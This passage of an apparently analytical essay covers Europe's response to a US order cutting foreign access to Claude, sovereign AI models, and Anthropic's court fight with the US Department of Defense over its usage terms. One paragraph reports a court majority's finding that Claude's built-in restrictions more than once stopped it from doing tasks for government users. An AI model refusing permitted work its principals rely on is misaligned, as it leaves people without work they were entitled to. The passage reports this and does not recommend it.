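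The shutdown also became a problem for Europe. The European Commission said that such controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and urged the EU to quickly reduce its dependence on foreign technology (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026).

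Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Running Claude on servers in Vienna wouldn't do much by itself to protect users abroad, because the June order covered foreigners wherever they were and Anthropic would still be an American company. Moving the company or its model parameters out of the United States might require the US government's permission.

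In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) argues that Europeans overreacted. He describes the order as a hasty response to an alleged security problem, and says a White House that wanted to coerce its allies has less self-destructive ways to do it than shutting off its most profitable companies' services. That seems right about the motive, but even an unintended cutoff would leave a hospital without its model, and the American government has declined to rule out a repeat. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, made guaranteed access to advanced chips and models his main request when he went to Washington to sign a supply-chain declaration, but according to Reiners he came back with nothing.

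Some states are building their own models. Switzerland's public universities released Apertus, an open-weight model trained on a national supercomputer, in September 2025, and India is funding several domestic developers. Nobody can switch such models off, but they are well behind the best American ones. Reiners expects many Europeans to find Chinese open-weight models hard to resist because of their price and performance, much as American businesses do. A European firm that downloads one still depends on a foreign company for the next version.

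### Can terms bind a powerful state?

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has tested this question. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

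Constantin reports that emails released by a court show the two sides arguing about limits on use, not about whether the department could have Claude at all. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and Anthropic got opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process, according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). Her order permanently blocked the measures in that case but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

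A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that somebody may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation under way abroad. The majority concluded that the department had good reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed. It also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the department had acted because of a contract term and not because of Anthropic's support for regulating AI.

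On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The technology industry association CCIA likewise objects that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

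Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample. As of early December, the court does not seem to have decided on the petition, so the exclusion stands. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar its use in defence work, including by contractors (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

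Anthropic's terms constrained the department in one sense, because it couldn't get Claude on the conditions it wanted. The judges worried most about the limits Anthropic had built into the model, which a customer can't ignore as it might a contract clause. But the terms couldn't make the department accept those limits or stop it from turning to a supplier with fewer. For now, Anthropic has also lost its place in the department's supply chain because it refused, and other developers with large government contracts will have noticed.

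Ghana's defence ministry has no comparable power over Anthropic. If it wants to use Claude for a purpose the terms forbid, it can ask for an exception or use another model. People in Ghana also gain less from the terms that Anthropic defended. The disputed surveillance clause protected Americans, so it wouldn't have prevented the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Ghanaians.
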